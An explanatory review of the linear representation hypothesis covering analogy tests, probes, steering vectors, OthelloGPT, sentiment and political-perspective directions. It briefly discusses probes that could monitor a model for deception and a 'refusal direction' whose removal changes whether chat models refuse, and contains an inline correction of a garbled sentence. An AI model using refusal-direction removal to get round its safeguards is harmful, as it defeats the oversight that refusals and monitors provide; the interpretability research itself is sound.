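# Concept directions in large language models: the evidence that meaning is organised linearly, and what it is worth for interpretability and alignment

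## What is a concept direction?

A large language model takes in text and computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Its intermediate results are long lists of numbers. Researchers use "concept" to mean a property of text that a person can name, such as being in French, being in the past tense or being about a woman. A concept direction is a direction in the space of those lists that researchers claim corresponds to one concept. If there is such a direction for French, how far a list lies along it estimates how French the text is, and pushing the list further along it should make the output more French. The *linear representation hypothesis* is a family of claims that models represent concepts in this way.

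### From a sentence to a list of numbers

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2024) uses the fragment "Long live the" in one of its experiments. The model in that experiment, Llama 2, first splits the text into tokens, which are words and word-pieces from a fixed vocabulary of about 32,000. Each token in the vocabulary has its own row of numbers in a large table, and the model looks up the rows for the tokens in the text. At this point "the" gets the same row whatever words surround it.

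A list of numbers like this is a vector, and each number in it is a coordinate. The vectors now pass through a stack of layers. Almost all current language models are transformers, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the transformer in terms of its residual stream: the running vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer makes two additions. The first comes from attention, which gives a weight to the current position and to each earlier one, and adds in a weighted mix of information drawn from them. The second comes from a feed-forward network, which works on one position at a time. In symbols, with $h_\ell$ for the vector after layer $\ell$,

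$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{feedforward}_\ell.$$

An activation is the vector that the model computes for a token at a given layer. *Gaperon*, the model examined in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers, and each activation is a list of 4,096 numbers. A three-token fragment therefore produces 96 activations, not counting the vectors from the initial lookup.

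Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last position has access to the whole fragment. The model therefore predicts the next token from the last position's vector. After the final layer, it rescales this vector (a step called layer normalisation) and compares the result with an unembedding vector for each token in the vocabulary. Each token's unembedding vector, such as the one for "queen", is the same in every text.

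### Dot products, angles and probabilities

The comparison is a dot product: multiply two vectors coordinate by coordinate and add up the results. Write $\lambda(x)$ for the final, rescaled activation of the text $x$ and $\gamma(y)$ for the unembedding vector of the token $y$. The dot product of the two is the token's score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(y \mid x) \propto \exp(\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y)).$$

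The symbol $\propto$ means "proportional to". The model raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so that the probabilities sum to one.

For example, suppose a model has two-dimensional activations and a vocabulary of two words, "king" and "queen". The final activation for "Long live the" is (4, −3), the unembedding vector of "king" is (1, 0) and that of "queen" is (1, 1). Then "king" scores 4×1 + (−3)×0 = 4, and "queen" scores 4×1 + (−3)×1 = 1. The scores differ by 3, and *e*³ is about 20, so "king" is about 20 times as likely as "queen", with probabilities of roughly 95% and 5%.

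Subtracting the vector for "king" from the vector for "queen" gives (0, 1). The dot product of (0, 1) with the activation is −3, which is exactly the logarithm of the odds of "queen" against "king". The activation's first coordinate doesn't affect the choice because it raises or lowers both scores equally. The activation's component along the direction (0, 1) therefore determines whether the model prefers "queen" to "king". Such a direction exists for any two words, even unrelated ones like "queen" and "turnip". This follows from the softmax formula and needs no experiment. The empirical part of the hypothesis is that one direction works for many pairs, so that "queen" minus "king" points the same way as "woman" minus "man" and "actress" minus "actor". This has to be tested, because training could have produced vectors for which it was false.

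The length of the vector (4, −3) is the square root of 4² + 3², which is 5. Its projection onto the direction (0, 1) is the part of it that lies along that direction, (0, −3). The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. For (4, −3) and (0, 1), it is −3 / (5 × 1) = −0.6. Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between the vectors, and is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point opposite ways. A subspace is the set of all vectors you can make by scaling and adding a given set of vectors. The vector (0, 1) alone gives a line through the origin, which is a one-dimensional subspace. A direction is half of such a line, so male-to-female and female-to-male are different directions on the same line.

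### King minus man plus woman

The idea is older than the transformer. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, trained a recurrent neural network, an earlier kind of language model, on 320 million words of broadcast news, with no labels for grammar or gender. The network learned one vector for each input word. The vector for "apple" minus the vector for "apples" was close to "car" minus "cars". In the example that became famous, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gave a vector very close to "queen".

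They tested this with questions of the form "*a* is to *b* as *c* is to what?" They took the vector for *b*, subtracted the vector for *a*, added the vector for *c*, and returned the word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to the result. On 8,000 grammatical questions such as "see is to saw as return is to what?", this method was right 39.6% of the time with their best vectors. It was right 16.5% of the time with the best vectors from latent semantic analysis, an older method based on word counts, and guessing would be right a small fraction of one percent of the time. The regularity was real and surprising, but even in the founding paper the method missed most of the questions.

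Later word vectors did much better on a successor known as the Google analogy test, and for a time the matter looked settled. Then Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, built a broader test, BATS, with 99,200 questions spread evenly over 40 relations. They trained one set of vectors with GloVe, a widely used method, and ran it on both. It scored 80.4% on the Google test and 28.5% on BATS. (Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, quote an earlier figure of 75% for GloVe, and draw the same contrast.)

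Much of the gap comes from the choice of questions. More than half of the semantic questions in the Google test concern countries and their capitals, which suit the method. With a second set of vectors, which Gladkova and colleagues built from word counts, accuracy at one typical setting was 77% on the capital questions and zero on questions that pair an animal with its shelter, such as fox and den. Results were generally good for regular grammatical endings but poor for synonyms, parts and wholes, and most facts about the world.

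The scoring was also a problem, because standard implementations exclude the three words in the question from the possible answers. When Linzen (2016) removed this exclusion in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, the method returned the word it had started from, *c*, in 93% of cases. Under this scoring, the answer to "man is to king as woman is to what?" is "king". Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) did the same with another set of vectors in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, and accuracy on the Google test dropped from 0.74 to 0.21.

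The offset between two related words is often small, so adding it hardly moves the starting point. If the starting word is excluded as an answer, the nearest remaining word may be correct simply because it is a neighbour. Linzen checked this by dropping the offset and returning the nearest neighbour of the starting word, which was correct for 70% of plurals. Subtracting the offset instead of adding it still got 45% of them right. *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* (2020) reports that "man is to apple as woman is to what?" gives "apples". The man-to-woman offset solved 22% of 550 test pairs, most of which have nothing to do with gender.

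The offsets must still contribute something, because in Linzen's main set of vectors the full method got 60% overall, 36 points more than the nearest-neighbour shortcut. *Analogies minus analogy test* (Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar, 2020) measured how consistent the offsets are without asking for an answer word. It found that the BATS relations were more consistent than chance, but only slightly so for relations of meaning. Word vectors therefore seem to contain consistent directions for grammatical endings and weak ones for most other relations.

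*Correction: the last sentence of the paragraph above came out garbled. It should read: "Word vectors, on this evidence, contain consistent directions for grammatical endings and weak ones for most other relations."*

Newer vectors show the same pattern. In *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2024), OpenAI's embedding model ada-002 scores 0.76 on the inflections in BATS but about 0.1 on its encyclopedic and lexical relations. The information may still be present when the offset method fails. On the encyclopedic questions, Google's PaLM-Gecko vectors score 0.12 with the offset method and 0.40 with a method that trains a small classifier to recognise the right kind of answer.

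### From words to contexts

In 2013-style word embeddings, each spelling has one vector. As Nissim and colleagues point out, the present and past tenses of "read" therefore share a vector, so no direction could separate them. A transformer also starts by looking up one vector per token, but attention then mixes in information from the surrounding text. By the middle layers, the activation at "read" in "yesterday she read" can differ from the one in "tomorrow she will read".

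To find a concept direction, researchers compare two texts instead of two words. Park and colleagues give the pair "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". Subtracting the first text's final activation from the second's gives a candidate for the male-to-female direction. With many examples, researchers can subtract the average activation for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it. This method is called difference in means.

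The word-vector results do not automatically apply to the activations inside a transformer. They concern fixed vectors, which a transformer has only at its input and output, while most of the later work studies the activations in between. Researchers had to gather new evidence with other methods, since they had largely stopped using the analogy test once vectors came to depend on context.

### Reading and writing with directions

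A linear probe predicts whether a concept is present by taking a weighted sum of activation coordinates, with weights fitted to labelled examples. In the two-word example, the weights (0, 1) turn the activation (4, −3) into −3, and the negative sign means "king".

A steering vector is a vector that an experimenter adds to a model's activations while the model runs, to change its output. Adding (0, 5) to the activation (4, −3) gives (4, 2). This leaves the score of "king" at 4 and raises the score of "queen" to 6, which makes "queen" about seven times as likely as "king".

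If many concepts worked like this, inspecting and correcting a model would take little computation. A probe on a 4,096-number activation takes 4,096 multiplications, few enough to run on every token the model processes, so someone worried about deception could watch for it without relying on what the model writes. Steering would change one behaviour without retraining, ideally without affecting others. A concept stored along a complicated curve would not allow such simple monitoring or steering. Probing and steering test different things, though. A probe can succeed on information that the model never uses, and Lee and colleagues insist on separating the claim that a concept can be read from an activation from the claim that the model's later computation depends on it.

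Lee and colleagues trace the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" to a 1976 cognitive science paper about people picturing numbers along a line, and credit its present use to a 2022 paper by Nelson Elhage and colleagues. Using Google Scholar in December 2025, they counted 2 new papers that used the phrase in 2022, 11 in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. These counts measure the phrase's popularity and are little evidence of whether the hypothesis is true. In a substantial share of the papers, researchers assume the hypothesis to justify a probe or a steering vector, without testing it for the model, layer and concept they are studying.

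## What exactly is being claimed?

Two researchers can both accept the linear representation hypothesis but disagree about most of what follows from it, because they may mean different things by it. The hypothesis may be a claim about how many concepts have directions, how a model combines concepts, whether a probe can detect them, or what happens when someone adds a vector to an activation. Any of these claims can be true while the others are false.

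### Some concepts or all of them

Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, divided the hypothesis by its scope. In the weak form, networks represent some or many of the features they use as directions. In the strong form, they represent all of them that way, or the vast majority. ("Feature" is the usual word in this literature. It is a little broader than "concept", because a feature can be any quantity that a network computes with, whether or not a person has a name for it.)

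Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, thought the weak form was well supported and the strong form was speculative. Finding more directions does little to support the strong form, because a search for directions will miss whatever the network stores in some other way. One proposed safety strategy is to list every feature in a model and check whether each is safe. If the strong form is false, a complete list of directions could still leave out part of what the model represents.

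The strategy also depends on what Smith calls monosemanticity, the assumption that each direction has a single meaning that a person can understand in isolation. Ordinary computer programs contain many variables that fail this test. A loop counter, for example, records how many times a step has run and corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. A model could store such a counter as a direction, and someone who looked only at the texts that activate it might never work out what it was for. In a later review of the post, Smith judged the strong form combined with monosemanticity to be wrong. Smith found the strong form alone easier to defend, but still doubted it.

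Researchers also differ over how much they require of a single direction. A direction for politeness might work in English emails but fail in Japanese ones. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists working across contexts and languages among several stronger properties a direction may have, and adds that a direction with only some of them is often good enough for steering.

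### Adding and scaling

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a representation is linear if each feature corresponds to a direction and the activation is a sum of those directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength. Chris Olah, a co-author, later called this definition confusing. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah pointed out that it combines two claims: that every feature is one-dimensional, and that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense.

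Olah cared mostly about the second claim, which he reduced to two tenets. The first, composition as addition, is that the model represents the presence of a feature by adding that feature's vector. The activation for feedback in an informal style would contain the sum of a vector for feedback and a vector for informal style. The second, intensity as scaling, is that the length of the added vector represents how strongly the feature is present, or the model's confidence that it's there. If a text is probably but not clearly about Monday, the model adds a shorter Monday vector.

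Both tenets allow a concept to span more than one dimension. The days of the week could lie on a circle in a two-dimensional plane, with Tuesday at one angle and Wednesday at the next, as long as a longer vector at Tuesday's angle meant "more clearly Tuesday" and not a different day. The second tenet excludes a code in which a short vector means Monday and a longer one in the same direction means Friday.

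Olah thought that most interpretability work could adapt to multidimensional features with little change, but that a failure of mathematical linearity would send researchers "back to the drawing board". In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) reports steering experiments whose results contradict both tenets. Hewitt accepts that models sometimes use a direction linearly, but denies that this is reliable enough to build safety work on.

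### Three kinds of evidence

Park and colleagues found that researchers were using "linear" in three senses. In the *subspace* notion, the differences between paired words or texts all lie along a common line, as "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man" are supposed to. In the *measurement* notion, a linear probe can predict the concept. In the *intervention* notion, adding a suitable vector changes the concept without changing others. Victor Veitch, a co-author, said in the talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?* that they started out trying to learn whether the hypothesis was true but were soon trying to work out what it meant.

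Park and colleagues proved that, at a model's final layer, the subspace notion implies versions of the other two. For probing, the result extends the earlier calculation for "king" and "queen" to every male–female pair. If the difference between the two words' unembedding vectors is, for every pair, a positive multiple of a single vector $\bar\gamma$, then the dot product of $\bar\gamma$ with the final activation gives the log-odds of the female word against the male word in any pair, up to a positive factor. The same $\bar\gamma$ works for "king"/"queen" and the French "roi"/"reine", though the factor may differ.

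The steering result starts from pairs of texts that differ only in gender and in things that cannot vary independently of it. If the final activations of all such pairs differ by positive multiples of one vector $\bar\lambda$, then adding $\bar\lambda$ raises the odds of "queen" against "king" and leaves the odds of "roi" against "king" unchanged. The vectors $\bar\gamma$ and $\bar\lambda$ need not be equal, but Park and colleagues construct a measure of angle, the causal inner product, under which the two correspond.

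Both theorems are conditional, so they don't show that any concept is linear in a trained model. They also apply only at the final layer, as Lee and colleagues stress, while most probing and steering takes place in the middle layers. A probe fitted to examples is also a different object from $\bar\gamma$. If the French examples are disproportionately about men, a probe for French can learn to respond to maleness as well. Lee and colleagues therefore add a fourth notion, linear separability, for the usual case, in which weights and a threshold learned from labelled examples separate texts with the concept from texts without it.

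In practice, a direction can satisfy one of these notions but not another. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) examines function vectors, which make a model carry out a given task when added to its activations. Some of them steered with over 90% accuracy, yet comparing the same vectors with the unembedding vectors produced no coherent set of words. The authors conclude that a function vector carries an instruction and does not point towards the answer. Other methods can sometimes still read the answer from the model. A small non-linear probe closed the gap between steering and decoding in five of the ten such cases they tried.

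### Writing a concept in and reading it out

Olah's tenets describe how a model writes concepts into an activation. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, treat reading them out as a separate claim. Let $z_i$ be the value of concept $i$ in a text, such as how much the text is about cats. *Linear representation* means that the activation $f$ is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, one per concept:

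$$f = z_1a_1 + z_2a_2 + \dots + z_ma_m = Az.$$

Each $a_i$ is the representation vector of its concept, and the matrix $A$ has these vectors as its columns. *Linear accessibility* means that each concept also has a probe vector $b_i$ whose dot product with the activation recovers the concept's value to within a small error $\varepsilon$:

$$|b_i\cdot f - z_i| < \varepsilon.$$

For example, take two concepts, cat and happy, in two dimensions, with these vectors:

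| | Representation vector | Probe vector |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Happy | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

A text with a cat value of 2 and a happy value of 3 has the activation 2×(1, 0) + 3×(1, 1) = (5, 3). The cat probe gives 5 − 3 = 2 and the happy probe gives 3, so both are exactly right. They work because each probe is perpendicular to the other concept's representation vector. The two representation vectors are not perpendicular to each other, and the method doesn't require them to be.

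Steering with the cat probe also changes happy. Adding (1, −1) to the activation gives (6, 2). The probes then give cat 4 and happy 2, so cat has risen by 2 but happy has fallen by 1. Adding the representation vector (1, 0) instead gives (6, 3), which is cat 3 and happy 3, so only cat changes. The reverse mistake is just as easy to make. Using cat's representation vector as a probe on the original activation gives 5 instead of 2, because it includes the happy value of 3.

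Adding a probe's vector to the activation always raises the probe's reading by the square of the vector's length, here 2, whatever the model does with the result. Checking a steering vector only with the probe it came from therefore provides no evidence about steering. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) reports that a linear probe could predict from a model's activations whether its reasoning would reach a correct answer. The researchers did not assume that the probe's direction would be the best one for steering, and built further candidates by other methods.

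One way to estimate representation vectors is to fit a probe that predicts the activation from the properties. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) calls this an encoding probe, and calls the usual kind, which predicts a property from an activation, a decoding probe. Neuroscientists have long used encoding probes on brain recordings. Difference in means also estimates the representation vector, but only if the two groups of texts match in everything else. Suppose the cat texts have average values of 2 for cat and 3 for happy, and the other texts have averages of 0 and 1. The mean activations are (5, 3) and (1, 1), and their difference, (4, 2), is twice cat's representation vector plus twice happy's. Adding this difference to an activation would make the text happier as well as more about cats.

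A model can also represent concepts linearly without making them linearly accessible. Add a third concept, rain, with the representation vector (0, 1), and suppose that each text contains only one of the three. Every activation lies along (1, 0), (1, 1) or (0, 1), and a simple rule can check which. But no probe vector works for cat. It would have to give 1 on (1, 0) and 0 on both (1, 1) and (0, 1). Since (1, 1) is the sum of the other two, that would require 1 + 0 = 0. When the concepts have strength 1, the best possible probe vector still has a worst-case error of one third. Garg and colleagues prove that linear accessibility is a stronger requirement than linear representation and takes more dimensions, whereas Elhage and colleagues had written that linear representations make features linearly accessible.

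Even when both hold, the two vectors for a concept can point in very different directions. Garg and colleagues start with a large set of nearly perpendicular vectors of length 1, one for each concept. They add one long vector to all of these to get the representation vectors, and a different long vector to get the probes. The two long vectors are nearly perpendicular to each other and to the original set. They therefore contribute almost nothing to the dot product of a probe with a representation vector, so the readings remain accurate, but they largely determine the directions of the probes and representation vectors. If the long vectors have length 3, the cosine similarity between a concept's probe and its representation vector is about 0.1, while that between the representation vectors of two different concepts is about 0.9.

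This cannot happen if all the vectors have length close to 1, because a concept's probe and representation vector must then nearly coincide. The construction is also deliberately odd, and it isn't evidence that trained models represent concepts this way. But it is relevant to a practical question about sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. They learn one set of weights to detect each feature and another to write it back, and researchers have been unsure which set gives the feature's true direction. On Garg and colleagues' account, a feature has one direction for detecting it and another for writing it back, and the two can differ.

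### When is a difference only a change of coordinates?

The distance between the two cat vectors depends on the coordinates used for the activations. Suppose we replace the first coordinate of every activation with the first minus the second, so that (5, 3) becomes (2, 3). This loses no information, and if the weights of the next layer change to match, the model produces the same output for every text. The representation vectors are now (1, 0) for cat and (0, 1) for happy, and the probes that recover 2 and 3 are also (1, 0) and (0, 1). In these coordinates, adding the cat probe doesn't change the happy value. Adding the cat probe to the activation is therefore a different intervention in each coordinate system, even though the model's outputs without the intervention are the same in both.

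Yao, Li and Liu (2026) make the general argument in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. If an invertible matrix $M$ turns each activation $h$ into $Mh$, then a displacement $v$ (a difference between activations, or a vector to add to them) becomes $Mv$. A probe $w$ has to become $(M^{-1})^{\top}w$ to keep its dot product with each activation the same, where $(M^{-1})^{\top}$ is the inverse of $M$ with its rows and columns swapped. They prove that in two or more dimensions, no coordinate-independent rule can convert a probe into a displacement unless a researcher first chooses an inner product, which defines lengths and angles. The difference between probes and displacements is easy to miss because a computer stores both as lists of the same length.

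So a claim about directions is incomplete until it specifies which changes of coordinates count as merely redescribing the same thing. The claim that "queen" minus "king" is parallel to "woman" minus "man" remains true under every invertible change of coordinates. A claim that two directions are perpendicular remains true under rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling, but not under the change made above. A claim about how long a steering vector must be doesn't remain true even under rescaling.

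Yao and colleagues apply this to research by Arditi and colleagues (2024) on why chat models refuse some requests. Arditi and colleagues computed one difference in means and used it in two ways. They added it to activations, which depends on its length, and removed each activation's component along it, which depends only on the line it lies on. Both interventions worked, and Arditi and colleagues reported them as evidence for a single refusal direction. Yao and colleagues accept both results but argue that the combined conclusion is stronger than either result establishes.

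One objection is that training produces one particular set of weights, whose geometry is a fact about the model people use. Yao and colleagues agree, but reply that researchers must show that the geometry recurs across training runs before drawing wider conclusions from it. The objection seems right for someone monitoring a single model, because a probe that works on that model is still useful even if another training run might have produced different coordinates. Yao and colleagues' argument matters more when researchers compare a probe with a steering vector by cosine similarity.

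Researchers also cannot avoid the problem by treating rotations as the only allowed changes of coordinates. Attention computes its weights from dot products between two sets of vectors, called queries and keys. In basic attention, doubling the first coordinate of every query and halving the first coordinate of every key leaves the model's output unchanged but alters the angles between the keys, so those angles cannot be properties of the function the model computes.

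### A version that evidence can refute

Lee and colleagues object that the weak form, stated in general, can hardly be refuted. If someone shows that a model stores a certain concept in no direction, a defender can always reply that it wasn't one of the "some" features the claim covers. Successes don't accumulate either, because a direction for one concept is no evidence of a direction for another. Even two groups that use the same name may be studying different concepts. One group's "gender" concerns pairs like "king" and "queen", while another's concerns bias in sentences about nurses. The models also keep changing, so a result may concern a model that few people still use.

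Taken literally, the weak form is already true, since a few examples are enough to establish "some". In the comments on the 2024 post, Smith conceded that the well-supported claim was little more than that more than zero things are represented linearly. The strong form is easier to refute, though how easy depends on its wording. One counterexample refutes a claim about "all features", but many may not refute a claim about "the vast majority", because nobody knows how many features a model uses. Lee and colleagues treat the circular representation of weekdays as evidence against the strong form. It is evidence against the claim that each feature has one direction, but a circle can satisfy both of Olah's tenets.

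They address this by making the claim about one concept at a time and fixing the model, the layer or other location, the definition of the concept and the data. They then turn the distinction between reading a concept and using it into two tests. *Formation* tests whether the concept becomes linearly readable, meaning that there are weights $W$ and an offset $b$ for which $Wh+b$ predicts the concept from the activation $h$ with an average error of at most $\varepsilon$. *Use* tests whether changing that representation in a specified way changes the output as it should if the concept had changed.

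The tolerance $\varepsilon$ must be smaller than the error rate achievable by guessing. If a concept appears in 1% of texts, a probe that always outputs "absent" is wrong only 1% of the time, so it would pass the formation test with a tolerance of 5%.

The cat example shows why the test of use requires the right change in the output and not just any change. Suppose the next layer uses only the second coordinate. The cat probe still recovers cat perfectly, so the concept has formed. But the model doesn't use it, so adding cat's representation vector (1, 0) doesn't affect the output. Adding the cat *probe* does change the output, because it lowers the second coordinate from 3 to 2. An experimenter who accepted any change as evidence would conclude that the model uses its cat concept, when the intervention had only made the text less happy.

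Lee and colleagues sort papers by how they use the hypothesis. Of these papers, 11 offer supporting examples, 6 offer counterexamples and nearly 40 use the hypothesis to justify a linear method. If the hypothesis is false for the model, layer and concept studied in one of the papers in the last group, that paper's measurements are still valid, but the hypothesis no longer justifies trying only linear methods.

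## Which concepts have been found as directions?

Researchers have tested concept directions most thoroughly in a small transformer trained on the board game Othello, where the concepts are the contents of the board's 64 squares. Researchers can label these without error, and the rules of the game determine exactly how the output should change if the contents of a square change. Results for sentiment, geography and politics are harder to interpret because those concepts have neither advantage.

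### The Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, OthelloGPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. They gave it only lists of moves such as "A4", without the board or the rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained copy. To rule out memorisation, they trained another copy without any games that begin with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still 0.02%.

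Li and colleagues then tried to read the board from the model's activations, which have 512 numbers each. Linear probes that classified each square as black, white or empty were wrong at least 20% of the time. Linear probes on an untrained network were wrong about 27% of the time, so training seemed to have added little. Probes made of small neural networks cut the error to 1.7%, and Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board non-linearly.

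In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same trained model but relabelled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. The table gives the percentage of squares that each kind of probe classified correctly.

| Probe and labels | First layer probed | Best layer |
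|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white, empty | 62.2 | 75.0 |
| Non-linear: black, white, empty | 63.4 | 98.7 |
| Linear: mine, yours, empty | 90.9 | 99.6 |

The gap arises because a disc's colour depends on the product of two variables. Let $m$ be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let $t$ be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. A disc is black when $m \times t = 1$ and white when $m \times t = -1$. No weighted sum of $m$ and $t$ has the right sign in all four cases, so a linear probe cannot get the colour from those two directions, however accurately they encode $m$ and $t$. A small neural network can compute the product.

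The 75% also makes sense, because a linear probe can detect whether a square is empty, and about 53% of the squares in Li and colleagues' data were empty. A probe that classified every empty square correctly and guessed the colours of the rest would score about 53 + 47/2, or 76%.

A failed linear probe may therefore mean only that the researcher chose the wrong concept. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. But a researcher who can keep redefining a concept until a linear probe works can protect the hypothesis from almost any failure. The redefinition is convincing here because it also passed a causal test.

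For that test, Nanda and colleagues took 1,000 positions and picked a disc in each. They added the probe's vector for the opposite owner to the activation at every layer, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. This reduced the average number of errors, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed, from 2.72 to 0.10. Li and colleagues' more elaborate method, which adjusts activations step by step using a non-linear probe, left 0.12. When Nanda and colleagues removed a disc instead of changing its owner, errors fell from 2.73 to 0.02. The probe vectors were therefore also good steering vectors, judged by the model's moves.

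The model does not rely only on the board directions to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30, there were increasingly positions where the correct moves could be read from an earlier layer than the complete board could. Almost every empty square may be legal late in the game, so a simpler calculation could be enough. Interventions on the board directions still worked in the second half of the game, cutting errors from 1.99 to 0.11.

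Later studies have confirmed these directions but also found complications. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports an experiment that erased the probe directions for each square and trained a new linear probe on what remained. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, about what random guessing among three answers would give, so the model seems to have no second linear representation of the board.

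In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) reproduced the 99% accuracy with 192 directions, one for each combination of square and label. They then built a probe with one vector per square, one vector per label and a shared rule for combining them. It matched the accuracy with about 58% as many weights, and they could compute the original directions from it. The directions for "mine at D3" and "mine at D4" can therefore be computed from the same "mine" vector, a connection that a plain list of directions doesn't show. Adding vectors for several squares at once also produced almost no errors, though they tried many combinations of strengths for each position, which makes a low error count easier to reach.

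In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that linear probes can separate legal from illegal moves in OthelloGPT and distinguish three ways of breaking the rules. This shows only that the distinctions can be read from the model's activations, since they left causal tests to future work. They also cite Vafa and colleagues, who found that a version of the model trained on championship games can predict a next move after one opening but reject it after another that leads to the same board. Accurate board probes therefore do not guarantee that a model treats identical boards the same way, although the version trained on random games did not have this fault.

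Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including larger ones such as Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. Because probes can pick up spurious correlations, they instead looked for a linear map from one model's activations to another's. The models' representations of the game aligned closely, which suggests that different architectures learn similar structure. The study did not repeat the comparison between "mine" and "black".

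### Sentiment

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) provide the fullest causal evidence for a sentiment direction in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. They studied GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.8 billion parameters, all very small by current standards. They filled a template for short film reviews with either positive words like "incredible" and "enjoyed" or negative words like "horrible" and "hated". They looked for a sentiment direction using five methods, including difference in means, a linear probe, and distributed alignment search, which trains a direction to change the model's output. In GPT-2's first layer, the five directions had cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.99 with one another, and at most 0.02 with a random direction.

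They tested the direction outside the template by projecting tokens from ordinary web text onto it. Among the most extreme 0.1% of tokens at each end, the sentiment indicated by the direction matched GPT-4's label in 78% to 89% of cases, depending on the method. Most tokens lie between the extremes and are neutral.

Their main causal test swaps a single component between two texts. If the activation for "great" has a component of 3 along the sentiment direction and the one for "terrible" has −2, they replace the 3 with −2 and leave the rest of the activation alone. In Pythia 1.4B they measured how often this reversed the model's preference between a positive and a negative continuation. Each figure is for the best layer:

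| Direction | Template reviews | Real reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 100% | 53.5% |
| Difference in means | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Random | 0% | 0.6% |

The real reviews are from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of human-labelled film reviews. Comparison with random directions shows that the effect isn't just a result of disturbing the activation. But a difference-in-means direction that looked excellent on the template changed few answers on real text. Distributed alignment search did much better, though Tigges and colleagues caution that it can overfit its training examples.

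They also removed the sentiment direction from Pythia 2.8B at every token and layer, using real reviews that the model had classified correctly. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%, a loss of about three quarters of the accuracy above the 50% expected from guessing. Removing random directions changed the results by less than 1%. Removing the sentiment direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points. A comma has no sentiment of its own, so the model must be storing the sentiment of nearby words there and using it later.

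Work on newer models offers some support. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Di Palma and colleagues (2025), who could read sentiment with linear classifiers across layers and sizes of the LLaMA family. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists steering experiments that shifted text from negative to positive in several models, including Llama 3 8B. It is less clear whether there is just one sentiment direction. Tigges and colleagues suspected that the direction they found would split into more specific ones. The 2026 paper examines this using pairs of texts that describe the same event positively and negatively, while varying how the sentiment is used.

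### Place and time

A concept can also be a quantity. Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) trained linear probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places, and the release dates of books, from activations in Llama 2 and Pythia models. A probe for latitude should give a higher number for Oslo than for Cape Town. *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (Kim, Evans and Schein, 2025) reports that the linear probes for place were accurate and that non-linear probes were no better.

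A linear probe can succeed while capturing only part of the information, and comparing it with a non-linear probe helps to check for this. If the non-linear probe does much better, as it did with black and white discs, the linear probe is missing some of the information. Equal performance suggests that it misses little, though this is still evidence only that the information can be read out, not that the model uses it.

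### Political perspective

Kim and colleagues applied the same approach to American politics. They prompted a model to write a statement by each of the 552 lawmakers in the 2019–2021 Congress, counting the president, and recorded its activations before it wrote anything. From these activations they tried to predict each lawmaker's DW-NOMINATE score, which political scientists calculate from voting records and which ranges from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

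The researchers tested Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna, in versions with about 7 billion parameters each. They probed the outputs of individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention layer, rather than the residual stream. Llama 2 has 1,024 of these heads. They fitted the probes on half the lawmakers and tested them on the other half, scoring them by Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and is 1 when they agree completely. The best head in each model scored between 0.85 and 0.86. Picking the best of 1,024 probes can inflate the top score by chance, but chance would not explain why many heads in the middle layers scored around 0.8.

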